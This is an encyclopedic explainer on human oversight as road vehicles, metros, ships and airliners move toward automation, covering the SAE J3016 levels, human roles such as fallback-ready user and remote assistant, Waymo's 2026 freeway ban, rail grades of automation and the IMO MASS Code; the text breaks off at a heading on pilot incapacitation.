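# Human oversight as vehicles and transport move from partial to full automation

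## What driving automation does and what is left to people

Driving automation uses hardware and software to do part or all of the driving on a sustained basis. Some systems only keep a car in its lane or hold its distance from the vehicle ahead. Others carry paying passengers through city traffic with nobody in the driver's seat. People nearly always still have some work to do, and that work changes as the automation does more. A person who used to steer may now watch a system steer, wait in case it reaches a limit, or advise the vehicle from a distant office over a data link. Human oversight is the part of this work in which people check the automation and step in where it falls short.

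Most of the field's terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually cite by its number, J3016. SAE, an engineering association, revised the document jointly with ISO, the international standards body. It defines terms but imposes no safety requirements.

### The parts of the driving task

In 1985 the psychologist J. A. Michon divided driving into three kinds of effort, and SAE International adopted the division. Strategic effort is planning a trip, including whether, when and where to go and which route to take. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, such as choosing a speed or deciding when to overtake. Operational effort is making the constant small corrections to steering, brake and accelerator that keep a car in its lane or get it round a sudden obstacle.

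In *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) describe driving as three nested loops. In their model, a driver makes strategic choices over minutes or hours, tactical ones over seconds or minutes, and operational ones within milliseconds or seconds. Each loop affects the others. For example, a decision to leave at the next exit requires a lane change, which requires turning the wheel.

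The dynamic driving task covers the tactical and operational parts of driving but not the strategic part. According to SAE International, it consists of steering, accelerating and braking, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. Because monitoring is part of the task, a car that steers and brakes by itself while a person watches for hazards performs only some of it.

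The main distinction in driving automation is between driver assistance systems and automated driving systems (ADS). A driver assistance system performs part of the dynamic driving task (steering, speed or both) while a person supervises it. An ADS performs the whole task while it is engaged. SAE International divides these two groups further into numbered levels. It excludes automatic emergency braking from both groups because the braking is momentary and doesn't change the driver's role. It also excludes ordinary cruise control because it holds a set speed regardless of traffic.

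People use "self-driving" for a vehicle with no driver in it, one whose occupant is not driving at that moment, and one that automates any part of the driving task. SAE International advises against the word because of this ambiguity. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, for example, requires the driver to pay attention to the road, so it is a driver assistance system.

### A motorway trip that meets roadworks

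Suppose a woman drives to a meeting in a city two hours away. She makes two strategic choices: when to leave, and to take the motorway rather than the coast road. She drives through her own town by hand. On the motorway she engages an automated driving system (ADS), which steers, sets the speed, overtakes a lorry and monitors the road ahead while she reads her notes.

The system can do this because a motorway on a dry morning lies inside its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed it. One example from SAE International is a system designed for access-controlled freeways in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. A domain can also be limited to a geographic area. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes a map of its domain in Northern California. The state's Department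 of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allowed Waymo to enlarge that domain in November 2025.

Forty minutes into the trip the lane markings fade, and for a short stretch the system relies on its digital map and the position of the vehicle in front. It then encounters cones, a closed lane and a crew at work. The ADS issues a takeover request, the signal that she must resume driving. (SAE International's term is "request to intervene", and UN rules use "transition demand".) The system keeps driving for at least several seconds while she puts down her notes, looks up and works out what is happening.

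The driver's time budget is the time between the takeover request and the point when the system can no longer drive safely. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, put it at at least six seconds and "probably much more" in a Reuters report that TimesLIVE carried in February 2026. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 180 metres in six seconds.

She takes the wheel, steers past the cones and drives on. Her response is the fallback, meaning what a person or system does when the automation fails or is about to leave its design domain. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate abilities because a system that drives well in normal conditions may be unable to handle its own failure. If a fault had left the car unable to continue, she would have pulled onto the shoulder and stopped. That would have put the car in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped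 state that reduces the risk of a crash.

A driver may be asleep when the car asks her to take over. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping systems, available from MarkLines, requires the car to suspend anything she is viewing on its built-in displays as soon as it makes this request, known as a transition demand. The system must also be able to stop the car if she does not respond. Stopping in a live lane next to roadworks is still hazardous. SAE International classes an automatic stop after an unanswered request as a "failure mitigation strategy", a last resort that is separate from the fallback.

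Other equipment would have changed her morning:

- **An ADS that performs its own fallback.** The system switches on the hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, stops and summons help. She can sleep through all of it.
- **A driver assistance system.** She should never have had her notes out. The system recognises only some of what is on the road and may hold its lane straight towards the cones with no alert at all. Spotting them is her job.
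- **A robotaxi.** SAE International uses almost exactly this case to illustrate remote assistance. The vehicle meets unannounced construction and signals that it cannot proceed, and a person elsewhere supplies a new path around the works. The ADS does the driving along that path. In remote driving, by contrast, the distant person would steer and brake.

Whenever an ADS is driving and the vehicle has no fault, these sequences start with the system detecting that it has reached a limit. That step can fail, and a takeover request or a remote assistant is little help if the software has not registered the roadworks ahead. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 after its software had repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In early November, three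 more Waymo vehicles entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass Highway Patrol units that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless vehicles from every freeway in the state. Waymo said that the construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions.

### The roles a person can have

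The woman on the motorway was the driver, then a person on standby, then the driver again. A person's role can change several times during a single trip.

| Role | Where the person is | What the person must do | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver's seat | The whole dynamic driving task | Nothing sustained |
| Supervisor | Usually the driver's seat | Watch the road and the driver assistance system, and correct it at once | Steering, speed or both |
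| Fallback-ready user | Usually the driver's seat | Stay able to drive, and take over on request or after an obvious vehicle fault | The whole task, until shortly after a takeover request |
| Passenger | Any seat | Nothing | The whole task and the fallback |
| Safety driver | Driver's seat of a test vehicle | Supervise an ADS under test and take control if necessary | The whole task, under observation |
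| Remote assistant | Elsewhere | Give information or advice when the ADS cannot manage a situation | The whole task, including while it receives advice |
| Remote driver | Elsewhere | Steer, brake and watch the road over a wireless link | Little or nothing |

SAE International classifies someone who supervises a driver assistance system as the driver and has no separate category for supervisors. The word "supervisor" is still useful, because watching a machine steer is different work from steering, and people may be good at one and bad at the other.

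The difference between a supervisor and a fallback-ready user is subtler. A supervisor must monitor, looking for trouble without waiting for an alert, while a fallback-ready user need only be receptive. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm ringing without having kept watch over it. The fallback-ready user may therefore look away from the road, but may not sleep, and must notice a burst tyre even if no takeover request follows.

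A safety driver does much the same work as a supervisor, but guards against the faults of an unfinished product rather than making up for what a finished one cannot do. The manufacturer intends to do without the safety driver later. Under California's permit rules, manufacturers must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to deploy, as California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* reported. Companies can also return to using safety drivers. After the November ban, Waymo said that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

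All these roles describe what a person is supposed to do. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the edition now in force, a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on "still has the role of driver". By the same logic, a fallback-ready user who nods off remains the fallback-ready user. This is a sensible way to assign duties, but nobody can infer from a system's label that a person is performing the role.

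### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation often describe the human role in terms of a control loop, which in engineering is the cycle of sensing a change, acting on it and sensing the result. One of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" for a person is in a 1972 American patent on automated aircraft control, where the computer could direct the planes without the controller. Later writers used the phrase loosely, some to mean that a driver's hands were off the wheel and others that the driver wasn't paying attention. Merat and Seppelt's group, which included researchers from universities, carmakers and the US road safety regulator, set out to define it.

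Merat and colleagues define whether a driver is in the loop by whether the person physically controls the vehicle and whether they monitor the driving situation. A driver who does both is in the loop. Someone who has handed over physical control but still monitors is on the loop. Anyone who does not monitor is out of the loop, including a driver who has both hands on the wheel but is thinking about something else. They treat these states as regions on a continuum. For example, a system that steers but lets the driver feel its forces through the wheel keeps that driver partly in the loop.

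Monitoring here means perceiving what is there, understanding it and anticipating what comes next, which takes more than looking at the road. On the motorway, a supervisor who is on the loop sees the cones, understands that the lane is closing, suspects that the system will not move over, and can change the outcome by taking the wheel. The woman reading her notes perceives none of this. She has the same wheel, but she cannot use it well until she has looked up and understood the scene.

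A fallback-ready user is therefore out of the loop by design. But Merat and colleagues suggest that such a person may in practice have to stay on the loop to respond well to a takeover request, and they call for studies of whether people can safely go directly from out of the loop to in the loop.

The scheme fits less well once a vehicle has no driver. In May 2026 Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo that drove through a freeway construction zone with police in pursuit. Slade told CBS News about seeing the construction signs, lights and police, and expecting to die. Slade was monitoring the situation as closely as anyone could, and by the letter of the definition was on the loop, but robotaxi passengers cannot take over the driving. At most, they can demand a stop in some vehicles. A remote assistant, by contrast, sees only what the vehicle's sensors transmit but can change the vehicle's plan.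 For these roles it is clearer to state separately what the person perceives and what the person can change.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Almost every assisted-driving system on the market in February 2026 required the driver to watch the road, according to a Reuters report in TimesLIVE. Mercedes-Benz, the only carmaker to have offered an eyes-off system in the United States, had recently halted its programme, while China had cleared its first eyes-off car two months earlier. The robotaxi company Waymo operates in 15 American cities and provides more than 500,000 paid driverless trips a week, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. California has barred its vehicles from freeways but they still run on surface streets there, and the company has suspended freeway service in other states as well. Its competitors include Amazon's Zoox and Tesla, whose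 Cybercab came under federal investigation one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). In June, a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

Millions of trips thus depend on people who supervise, stand by or help from a distance. Can people do these jobs, which consist mostly of waiting for something to go wrong? Who is responsible for the harm when a person, a system or the handover between them fails? And when may a manufacturer or a regulator remove the person entirely?

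## The six levels of driving automation

Laws, crash reports and advertisements usually summarize how a person and a driving system divide the driving with a number from 0 to 5. The numbers come from SAE International's J3016, which ISO publishes in an equivalent version as ISO/SAE PAS 22736. J3016 defines each level by who does which part of the driving and by whether the system works only in certain conditions.

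| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who is the fallback | Design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
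| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A Level 0 car may still have automatic emergency braking or blind-spot warnings. Levels 1 and 2 are both driver assistance systems in the ordinary sense, but SAE International uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1 and "driver support" for both. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead while the driver steers, is a typical Level 1 feature. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS).

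Standards catalogues still list the April 2021 edition of SAE International's document as the latest. ISO had marked its counterpart for revision by October 2025, and ISO and SAE International, again working jointly, have been preparing the successor since August 2023.

### Three questions that settle the level

Anyone who knows what a system's designers intended can place it with three yes-or-no questions:

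1. Does the system perform the whole dynamic driving task while it is engaged? If not, it is at Level 2 or below.
2. If it does, must a person be ready to take over? If so, it is at Level 3.
3. If nobody need be ready, is the operational design domain limited? If so, it is at Level 4, and otherwise at Level 5.

SAE International uses five criteria to define the six levels. Two of them separate Levels 0, 1 and 2. The system handles neither steering nor speed at Level 0, one of them at Level 1 and both at Level 2. These differences matter little for oversight, because the driver has to watch the road at all three levels.

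The answer to the first question depends on who watches the road. If a car's designers rely on the driver to spot what it misses, the answer is "no", even if the car changes lanes and stops at traffic lights by itself.

The second question is easy to get wrong, because some Level 4 systems also ask people to drive. A Level 4 motorway feature may alert a sleeping passenger shortly before her exit so that she can drive the rest of the way. If she stays asleep, the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition by itself, whereas a Level 3 system relies on a person to take over. The 2018 edition of SAE International's J3016 standard let Level 4 systems issue the same "request to intervene" as Level 3 systems, but the 2021 edition reserves the term for Level 3. According to SAE International's *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'*, an interview with J3016 committee chair Barbara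 Wendling, the main change in 2021 was a clearer distinction between these two levels.

Waymo's robotaxis are at Level 4 because they keep to a mapped area. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere in its region of the world that a typically skilled person reasonably could. It would still count as Level 5 if it pulled over to wait out a snowstorm, or if its maker kept it inside the United States for purely legal reasons. No system had reached Level 5 by the start of 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the scale from the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

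### A level belongs to a feature and its design

One car can operate at several levels. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that its owner can drive entirely by hand but that also has adaptive cruise control (Level 1), highway assistance (Level 2), a traffic-jam feature (Level 3) and automated valet parking (Level 4). The term "a Level 3 car" is therefore imprecise. During a single commute, the owner may drive, supervise, stand by to take over and finally walk away while the car parks itself.

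A feature's level records what the manufacturer designed it to do. SAE International says levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that no set of tests could conclusively identify a feature's level. A feature designed for Level 5 would still be Level 5 even if it encountered a particular road it could not handle.

A Level 4 system can use simpler technology than a Level 3 system. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have operated at Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep everything else out of their way. A Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International acknowledges that the division of work and the conditions of use are independent of each other, and that it combined them in one scale for simplicity. A level therefore means little unless the design domain is also given.

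### Hard cases

A Level 2 system that takes its owner from home to the office and back for six weeks without a mistake is still at Level 2. Those sixty or so trips are weak evidence of reliability, and they don't change what the designers left to the driver. SAE International expects every Level 3 or 4 feature, but not Level 2 features, to monitor the limits of its design domain and enforce them while engaged. A Level 2 feature may therefore keep operating in conditions its designers never meant it to handle.

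The definitions also affect what counts as a failure. The 2018 edition of SAE International's standard excludes temporary lapses caused by the inherent design limits of a Level 1 or 2 system. If the system misses a stationary lorry because of such a limit, it has not failed under the standard, and the driver remains responsible for noticing the lorry.

The safety driver in a prototype robotaxi supervises a system while it steers, much as a commuter does in a Level 2 car. But SAE International classifies a test vehicle by the design intended for production, so a Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 however closely the safety driver supervises it. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) follows the same rule and treats prototypes with a test driver on board as Levels 3 to 5. The level alone therefore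 does not determine how much watching a person has to do.

Tesla's Cybercab is a harder case because its crashes were in two files in autumn 2026. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collects crash reports for ADS in one and for Level 2 systems in the other. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article that its publisher produced with AI and then edited, found four crashes in each file. The ADS reports all came from Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin. The Level 2 reports involved test cars with steering wheels and human test drivers in Philadelphia, Tampa, Lehi in Utah, and Austin. Neither the city nor the presence of a person watching explains the split, because Austin crashes are in both files and one car in the ADS file had a safety monitor on board.

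Under J3016, whether the Level 2 label is right depends on which feature was engaged. The label is right if the test cars were running a feature that Tesla designed for a supervising driver. It is wrong if they were running a prototype of Tesla's driverless system, because the presence of a test driver does not make that system Level 2. Tesla redacted the narratives in all four Level 2 reports as confidential, so outsiders have little evidence of which feature was in use. NHTSA may also use its own criteria for reporting, since SAE International describes its levels as technical rather than legal.

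If the user of a Level 3 car sleeps through a takeover request and the car then brakes to a halt in its lane, SAE International still classifies the car as Level 3. Although it stopped without human help, the stop came after the ADS had disengaged and so is not part of the fallback. Even a feature that can park the car on an empty shoulder is Level 3 if it still needs a person where there is no shoulder. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition whenever the fallback requires one.

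SAE International does not require a Level 3 car to stop if its driver fails to take over. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objected to this in his blog, Safe Autonomy (2021), giving the example of a car in a traffic jam that hits the vehicle ahead at up to 60 km/h because its driver did not take over within ten seconds. He suggested that a safe Level 3 car would need to stop in its lane whenever it could not reach a minimal risk condition, and would need a design domain in which such stops are acceptably safe. It would also have to respond to every vehicle failure that matters for safe driving, even with the driver asleep. UN Regulation 157 partly fills the gap in SAE's definition by requiring the lane-keeping systems it covers to be able to stop the car.

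A vehicle with an empty driver's seat can also be operating at Level 2 or Level 3. In one of SAE International's Level 2 examples, the driver stands outside the car while it parks, holding down a button on the key fob and releasing it if a dog runs into the way. That person is a remote driver because they must still watch for obstacles. At Level 3, the fallback-ready user may be in a distant office. SAE International excluded vehicles built for driverless operation from Level 3 in 2018 "after considerable debate", but admitted them in 2021 provided that the remote user can notice both takeover requests and obvious vehicle failures.

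### From a German legal study to a common scale

The levels of driving automation originated in a 2013 report by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) on the legal consequences of increasing vehicle automation. SAE International largely adopted them in the first version of J3016, published in January 2014. It changed their names and added Level 5, along with terms such as "dynamic driving task" and "minimal risk condition".

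NHTSA had proposed a rival scale in 2013. The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a research consortium, compared the three schemes in its *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* and found that SAE's scheme best met its five criteria for a good set of levels. The US Department of Transportation then used the six levels in its policy on automated vehicles, which, according to *Heavy Duty Trucking*, made J3016 the de facto global standard.

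The first edition defined only Levels 3 to 5 in detail, as In Compliance Magazine's *SAE Publishes New J3016 Information Report* noted. Two years later, SAE International (2016) filled in the details of the lower levels, which include the supervised systems that most owners of assisted cars now use.

### Disputes over the numbers

SAE International describes its levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, as nominal, meaning that the numbers serve as names and imply no ranking by merit, sophistication or order of introduction. People nevertheless tend to read the scale as a ladder that carmakers ought to climb. The order in which the technology arrived partly supports SAE's position. According to Kommersant, Waymo offered the first Level 4 taxi service in 2020, a year before Honda sold the first Level 3 car.

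But the disclaimer comes on page 36 of a 41-page document, and five pages later SAE International undercuts it by listing, among its improvements on the German scheme, distinctions that provide for "a step-wise progression through the levels". The names also run from "partial" through "conditional" and "high" to "full". Readers would naturally see an order in this. A colour chart that Heavy Duty Trucking described works better because it separates the levels that require human supervision from those that don't.

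The six levels are a problem for oversight if they make Level 3 look like a natural stage between supervising a system and riding in it. Van Nes, Christoph and van Schagen (2025), in *How to navigate the intermediate levels of vehicle automation?*, warn that introducing automated features step by step creates its own risks. People may rely too much on a system, have too little or too much to do, or lose track of which mode the car is in. They could easily lose track in SAE International's example of a car with features at four levels, which, according to the standard, engage one after another and can share most of their hardware. The car may seem to the person in the seat to be doing the same thing throughout, even as their duty to watch the road comes and goes.

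"Level 2+" is an attempt to subdivide Level 2, which has become very broad. Level 2 includes both systems that only keep a car centred in its motorway lane behind the vehicle ahead and systems that drive across a city under supervision. A UN meeting in Geneva broadened it further in January 2026, according to *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026), a report on the Hungarian motoring site Vezess. Under the new rules, driver assistance systems may start some manoeuvres themselves, such as changing lanes or overtaking, where previously they followed the driver's decisions. Drivers may also take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The trade calls this "Level 2++", but it is still legally Level 2, and the driver must keep paying attention.

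SAE International does not recognize plus signs in its levels. A feature can have only one level, and the standard rules out fractions such as 2.5 because they would obscure who does what. Instead, the standard pairs the level with the design domain and calls this a usage specification. A buyer learns more from "Level 2 on access-controlled freeways" than from "Level 2+", but still cannot tell whether the car will initiate overtaking, which the levels cannot express.

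SAE International still has the stronger argument. A plus sign suggests that the driver can watch a little less, but the driver's duty to watch has not changed. If anything, watching gets harder, because the driver must now anticipate manoeuvres that the system selects. The safety researchers in Vezess's report fear that drivers will pay less attention as the system does more.

Relying on design intent is harder to defend. The manufacturer decides a feature's design domain, level and proper use. It knows the design better than any outsider, but it also has an interest in those decisions. For example, a company that assigns Level 2 to its system keeps every customer in the role of driver.

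Outsiders can partly check the level claimed for a system, because SAE International derives the roles of the user and the system from the design and the user instructions, and outsiders can read the instructions. A system that cannot issue a takeover request is not at Level 3, even if it is marketed as such. SAE International counts a feature claimed to be Level 4 as Level 3 if it occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback.

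Those checks catch a maker who claims too high a level but are nearly useless against one who claims too low a level, because the definitions set minimum capabilities and no maximum. A company could develop a system for driverless use and sell it for years as Level 2, with a supervising driver, and outsiders would see nothing that contradicted the label. Only the company's internal design documents would show that the system was designed for driverless use. A regulator that ties obligations to the level therefore needs access to those documents, or a rule of its own based on what the system does on the road.

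The levels differ mainly in what they require of a person, so another criticism, that the scale describes machines and takes people's abilities for granted, is slightly unfair. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), written for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes how its technical vocabulary expanded to recognise human roles. The standard's 2018 edition discusses monitoring the user as a countermeasure to over-reliance and misuse, and describes this as useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3.

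J3016 recognises a human role but does not address whether people can fill it. It requires a takeover request to leave "sufficient time" but does not say how long a person needs. The 2018 version based this on "a typical person", and the 2021 version on the fallback-ready user, who is by definition qualified, able to drive and receptive to the request. Because the definition assumes a capable user, it cannot show whether real users are capable. SAE International can fairly reply that a document defining terms should not set performance limits, and the standards bodies do cover some of these matters elsewhere. Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List*, for example, includes an October 2025 ISO document on driver readiness and intervention at Level 2. Problems arise when lawmakers or carmakers rely on J3016's definitions alone.

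### Naming the duty instead

One alternative is to drop the numbers and tell people what they have to do. The labels vary, but most resemble these:

| Label | SAE levels it roughly covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on, eyes on | Level 1 and some Level 2 systems | Which part of the driving the system does |
| Hands off, eyes on | Other Level 2 systems | That the driver may need the wheel at any moment |
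| Eyes off | Level 3 | That the person must stay awake and answer a takeover request |
| No driver | Levels 4 and 5 | Where the vehicle can go, and who drives the rest of the way |

These labels are easier for drivers to use than the numbered levels. A driver can follow the instruction "eyes on" without looking up a definition, which "Level 2" would require, and a dashboard can display it whenever the driver's duty changes.

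People often attach the labels to the SAE levels, though the two schemes don't fully match. Kommersant pairs Level 1 with "hands on", Level 2 with "hands off", Level 3 with "eyes off" and Level 4 with "mind off", but many Level 2 systems require hands on the wheel. Autotypos' *Τα «επίπεδα» που θα αλλάξουν δραματικά τον τρόπο που οδηγάμε*, a Greek motoring site's explainer, notes that only some, such as Ford's BlueCruise, let the driver take both hands off, and only under certain conditions. Under the new UN rules, one system could allow hands-off driving on the motorway and require hands on the wheel after the exit, while remaining at Level 2 throughout. The driver has to watch the road in both cases, so hand position is a poor guide to how much supervision a system needs.

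"No driver" has a different weakness. It fits a robotaxi well enough, but not the Level 4 motorway feature. A passenger using that feature can sleep for two hours but must be able to drive afterwards, and so needs a licence and should be sober. "Mind off" describes those two hours more accurately. It also makes clear, by contrast, that a Level 3 user who has stopped watching still has something to attend to. UK law has a related category, the "user-in-charge", for a person in a car that is driving itself.

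Duty labels such as "eyes off" can coexist with SAE levels, because engineers need to know whether the system or a person performs the fallback, which "eyes off" does not specify, while owners need to know whether they may look at a phone. The labels would help most at the change from Level 2 to Level 3, where the car's behaviour may look the same but the person's duty is quite different.

Both schemes still set the driver's duty in advance and make it the same for everyone, however tired the driver is. Van Nes and colleagues want to start instead from the respective strengths of driver and automation. They propose human-centred driving modes and a "Driver/Automation Fitness Plane" that considers driver and automation together. Their approach treats the driver's fitness as something to assess, whereas J3016 assumes it. The proposal is conceptual and intended to guide research, and it does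 not yet rival J3016, which governments have already written into policy.

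## Levels of automation in trains, ships and aircraft

Urban railways had numbered grades of automation by 2009, before the German study that defined levels for cars. Like the car levels, the rail grades divide work between people and machines. Because nobody steers a train, the grades depend on whether a person or a machine starts it, stops it, closes the doors and deals with emergencies.

### Grades of automation on urban railways

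The International Association of Public Transport (UITP) defined the grades of automation (GoA), and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) later adopted them in its standard IEC 62290, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Future issues and challenges*. The third edition of the standard's first part (IEC, 2025) covers GoA 1 to 4. Some writers add a GoA 0 for driving by sight with no automatic protection, which UITP's *Automated metros* compares to a tram in street traffic.

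| Grade | Starts the train | Stops the train | Closes the doors | Handles emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA 0, on-sight | Driver | Driver | Driver or other staff | Driver |
| GoA 1, non-automated | Driver | Driver, with automatic braking if the train exceeds a limit | Driver or other staff | Driver |
| GoA 2, semi-automated | Driver | System | Driver | Driver |
| GoA 3, driverless | System | System | Attendant | Attendant |
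| GoA 4, unattended | System | System | System | System, with help from a control centre |

At GoA 2 the driver still sits in the cab, and Railway News' *What is Automatic Train Operation* lists the driver's remaining jobs as starting the train, working the doors and handling emergencies. At GoA 3 the cab is empty, but someone must be on board for the train to run safely. London's Docklands Light Railway is the usual example, because its attendants close the doors. Staff may also ride on GoA 4 trains. Community of Metros' *Research* describes attendants who work in the passenger cars of unattended lines, although the formal definitions assume that anyone on board is needed to run the train.

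The rail grades have no equivalent of the fallback-ready user in a Level 3 car, the role that has proved hardest to define on the road. Railways went from a driver who watches the track to an attendant who walks through the train. A Docklands attendant may have to deal with a fault, but does not have to be ready to take control of a moving train within seconds.

### Why metros lost their drivers first

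The Port Island Line in Kobe, Japan, was the first fully driverless urban rail network, and the metro in Lille was the second, according to Wikipedia's *List of automated train systems*. They opened in 1981 and 1983, nearly four decades before Waymo's driverless taxis.

Metros were easier to automate than road vehicles because they run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, and many unattended lines also have platform doors that keep people off the track. The train therefore has little need to detect cyclists or predict what pedestrians will do. Trams support this explanation, because they also run on rails but share the street, and their drivers still drive by sight.

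Central signalling removes most of the remaining uncertainty. Equipment on the train and beside the track locates each train, and the control system calculates how far each one can safely go. Continuous data transmission and real-time supervision of train movements are central to the IEC standard. One metro operator controls every vehicle on the line, whereas a robotaxi has to predict what other road users will do.

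If a metro train loses contact with the signalling, it can brake to a halt, and the system keeps the train behind it at a distance. But stopping can sometimes be dangerous. A train on fire in a tunnel should normally continue to the next station, where passengers can get out, and a long halt between stations may tempt people to climb down onto the track. The *Goal-setting Principles* for unattended trains from the UK's Office of Rail and Road therefore include responding to passengers' behaviour when no staff are on board.

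People in a control centre handle much of this. They watch the whole line, talk to passengers and send staff to a stranded train. The train has usually stopped by the time they are needed, so they have minutes to find out what is wrong.

### Ships: from four degrees to modes of operation

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, used four degrees of autonomy in a review of its rules that began in 2018:

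1. Seafarers on board operate the ship with automated processes and decision support, and stay ready to take control of anything that runs unsupervised.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, but seafarers on board can take over.
3. People elsewhere control the ship, and no seafarers are on board.
4. The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

These degrees combine where the people are with how much the software decides, so a ship that navigates itself with a full crew aboard fits none of them well.

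IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which its Maritime Safety Committee adopted in May, replaces the degrees with "modes of operation". For each autonomous or remotely operated function, the ship's documents should state which person or software performs it, who supervises it, and whether they are on board or ashore. One ship can thus use remote control for voyage planning and autonomous operation for collision avoidance, and it can change modes between the open sea and a harbour. These descriptions are longer than a number, but an inspector can learn from them what each person is supposed to be doing.

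The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). It is voluntary for now, and IMO words its provisions with "should".

Every ship under the code should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, whatever the mode. The master may work ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several people can serve as master during one voyage, but only one at a time, and each should have time to understand the situation before taking command. An autonomous navigation system should not use a voyage plan, or a change to one, until the master has approved it.

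A remote operations centre should hold a certificate for each ship it operates. Its operators should be at least as well qualified as the international convention on seafarers' training requires, with further training in remote operation. Only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, and both the ship and the centre should show which location has control. If the centre fails, the ship should remain in a safe state. IMO also notes that adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of the approval.

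The people responsible for the ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" its autonomous functions, and should have "ample time" to do so. IMO doesn't give a figure for this, just as SAE International gives none for the "sufficient time" a driver should have. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*, Saudi Arabia proposed adding provisions on how people and automation interact, but the committee postponed the subject to a later trial period. IMO has therefore assigned the duty to take over before establishing how well remote crews can perform it.

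Stopping safely is also harder for a ship than for a car, which can pull onto a hard shoulder. A ship with its engines off drifts, possibly into a shipping lane or onto rocks. The code therefore calls for predefined fallback states, which a ship enters when it can no longer stay within its operational envelope, the capabilities and limits set for the whole ship. Some ships should have more than one independent fallback state, and remote staff or the ship itself should be able to drop anchor. A fallback state corresponds to a car's minimal risk condition, except that the ship may have to keep operating to remain in it.

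IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 1 July 2030 as the latest date for adopting a mandatory code, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 target for adoption. Operators still have little experience to draw on. Japan's MEGURI 2040 project, one of the larger efforts, is running trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres.

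### Airliners with one pilot at the controls

Airline cockpits once held a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as the pilots. Automation took over the work of those three, and crews shrank to two pilots. European rules still require two pilots on commercial flights in jets and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, although an autopilot does most of the flying in cruise.

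Aircraft manufacturers have proposed two ways to further reduce the number of pilots at the controls. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies alone from take-off to landing. A limited version of the first already exists, in which a pilot may take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. Extended minimum-crew operations would lengthen the other pilot's time alone to two hours or more.

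The manufacturers argue that current cockpits are automated enough for one pilot to fly alone for long periods, given further equipment and new procedures. The aircraft would detect if that pilot became incapacitated, wake the other one and keep flying steadily in the meantime. Airbus has also set out to simplify the cockpit and give the pilot more help with system failures. Airlines could then carry fewer pilots on long-haul flights, which now need extra crew so that pilots can rest.

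The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether flights with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flights with two. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) compared the two in scenarios ranging from a fuel leak to a hijacking. They drew on a large survey of pilots, earlier research and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators.

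#### Incapacitation

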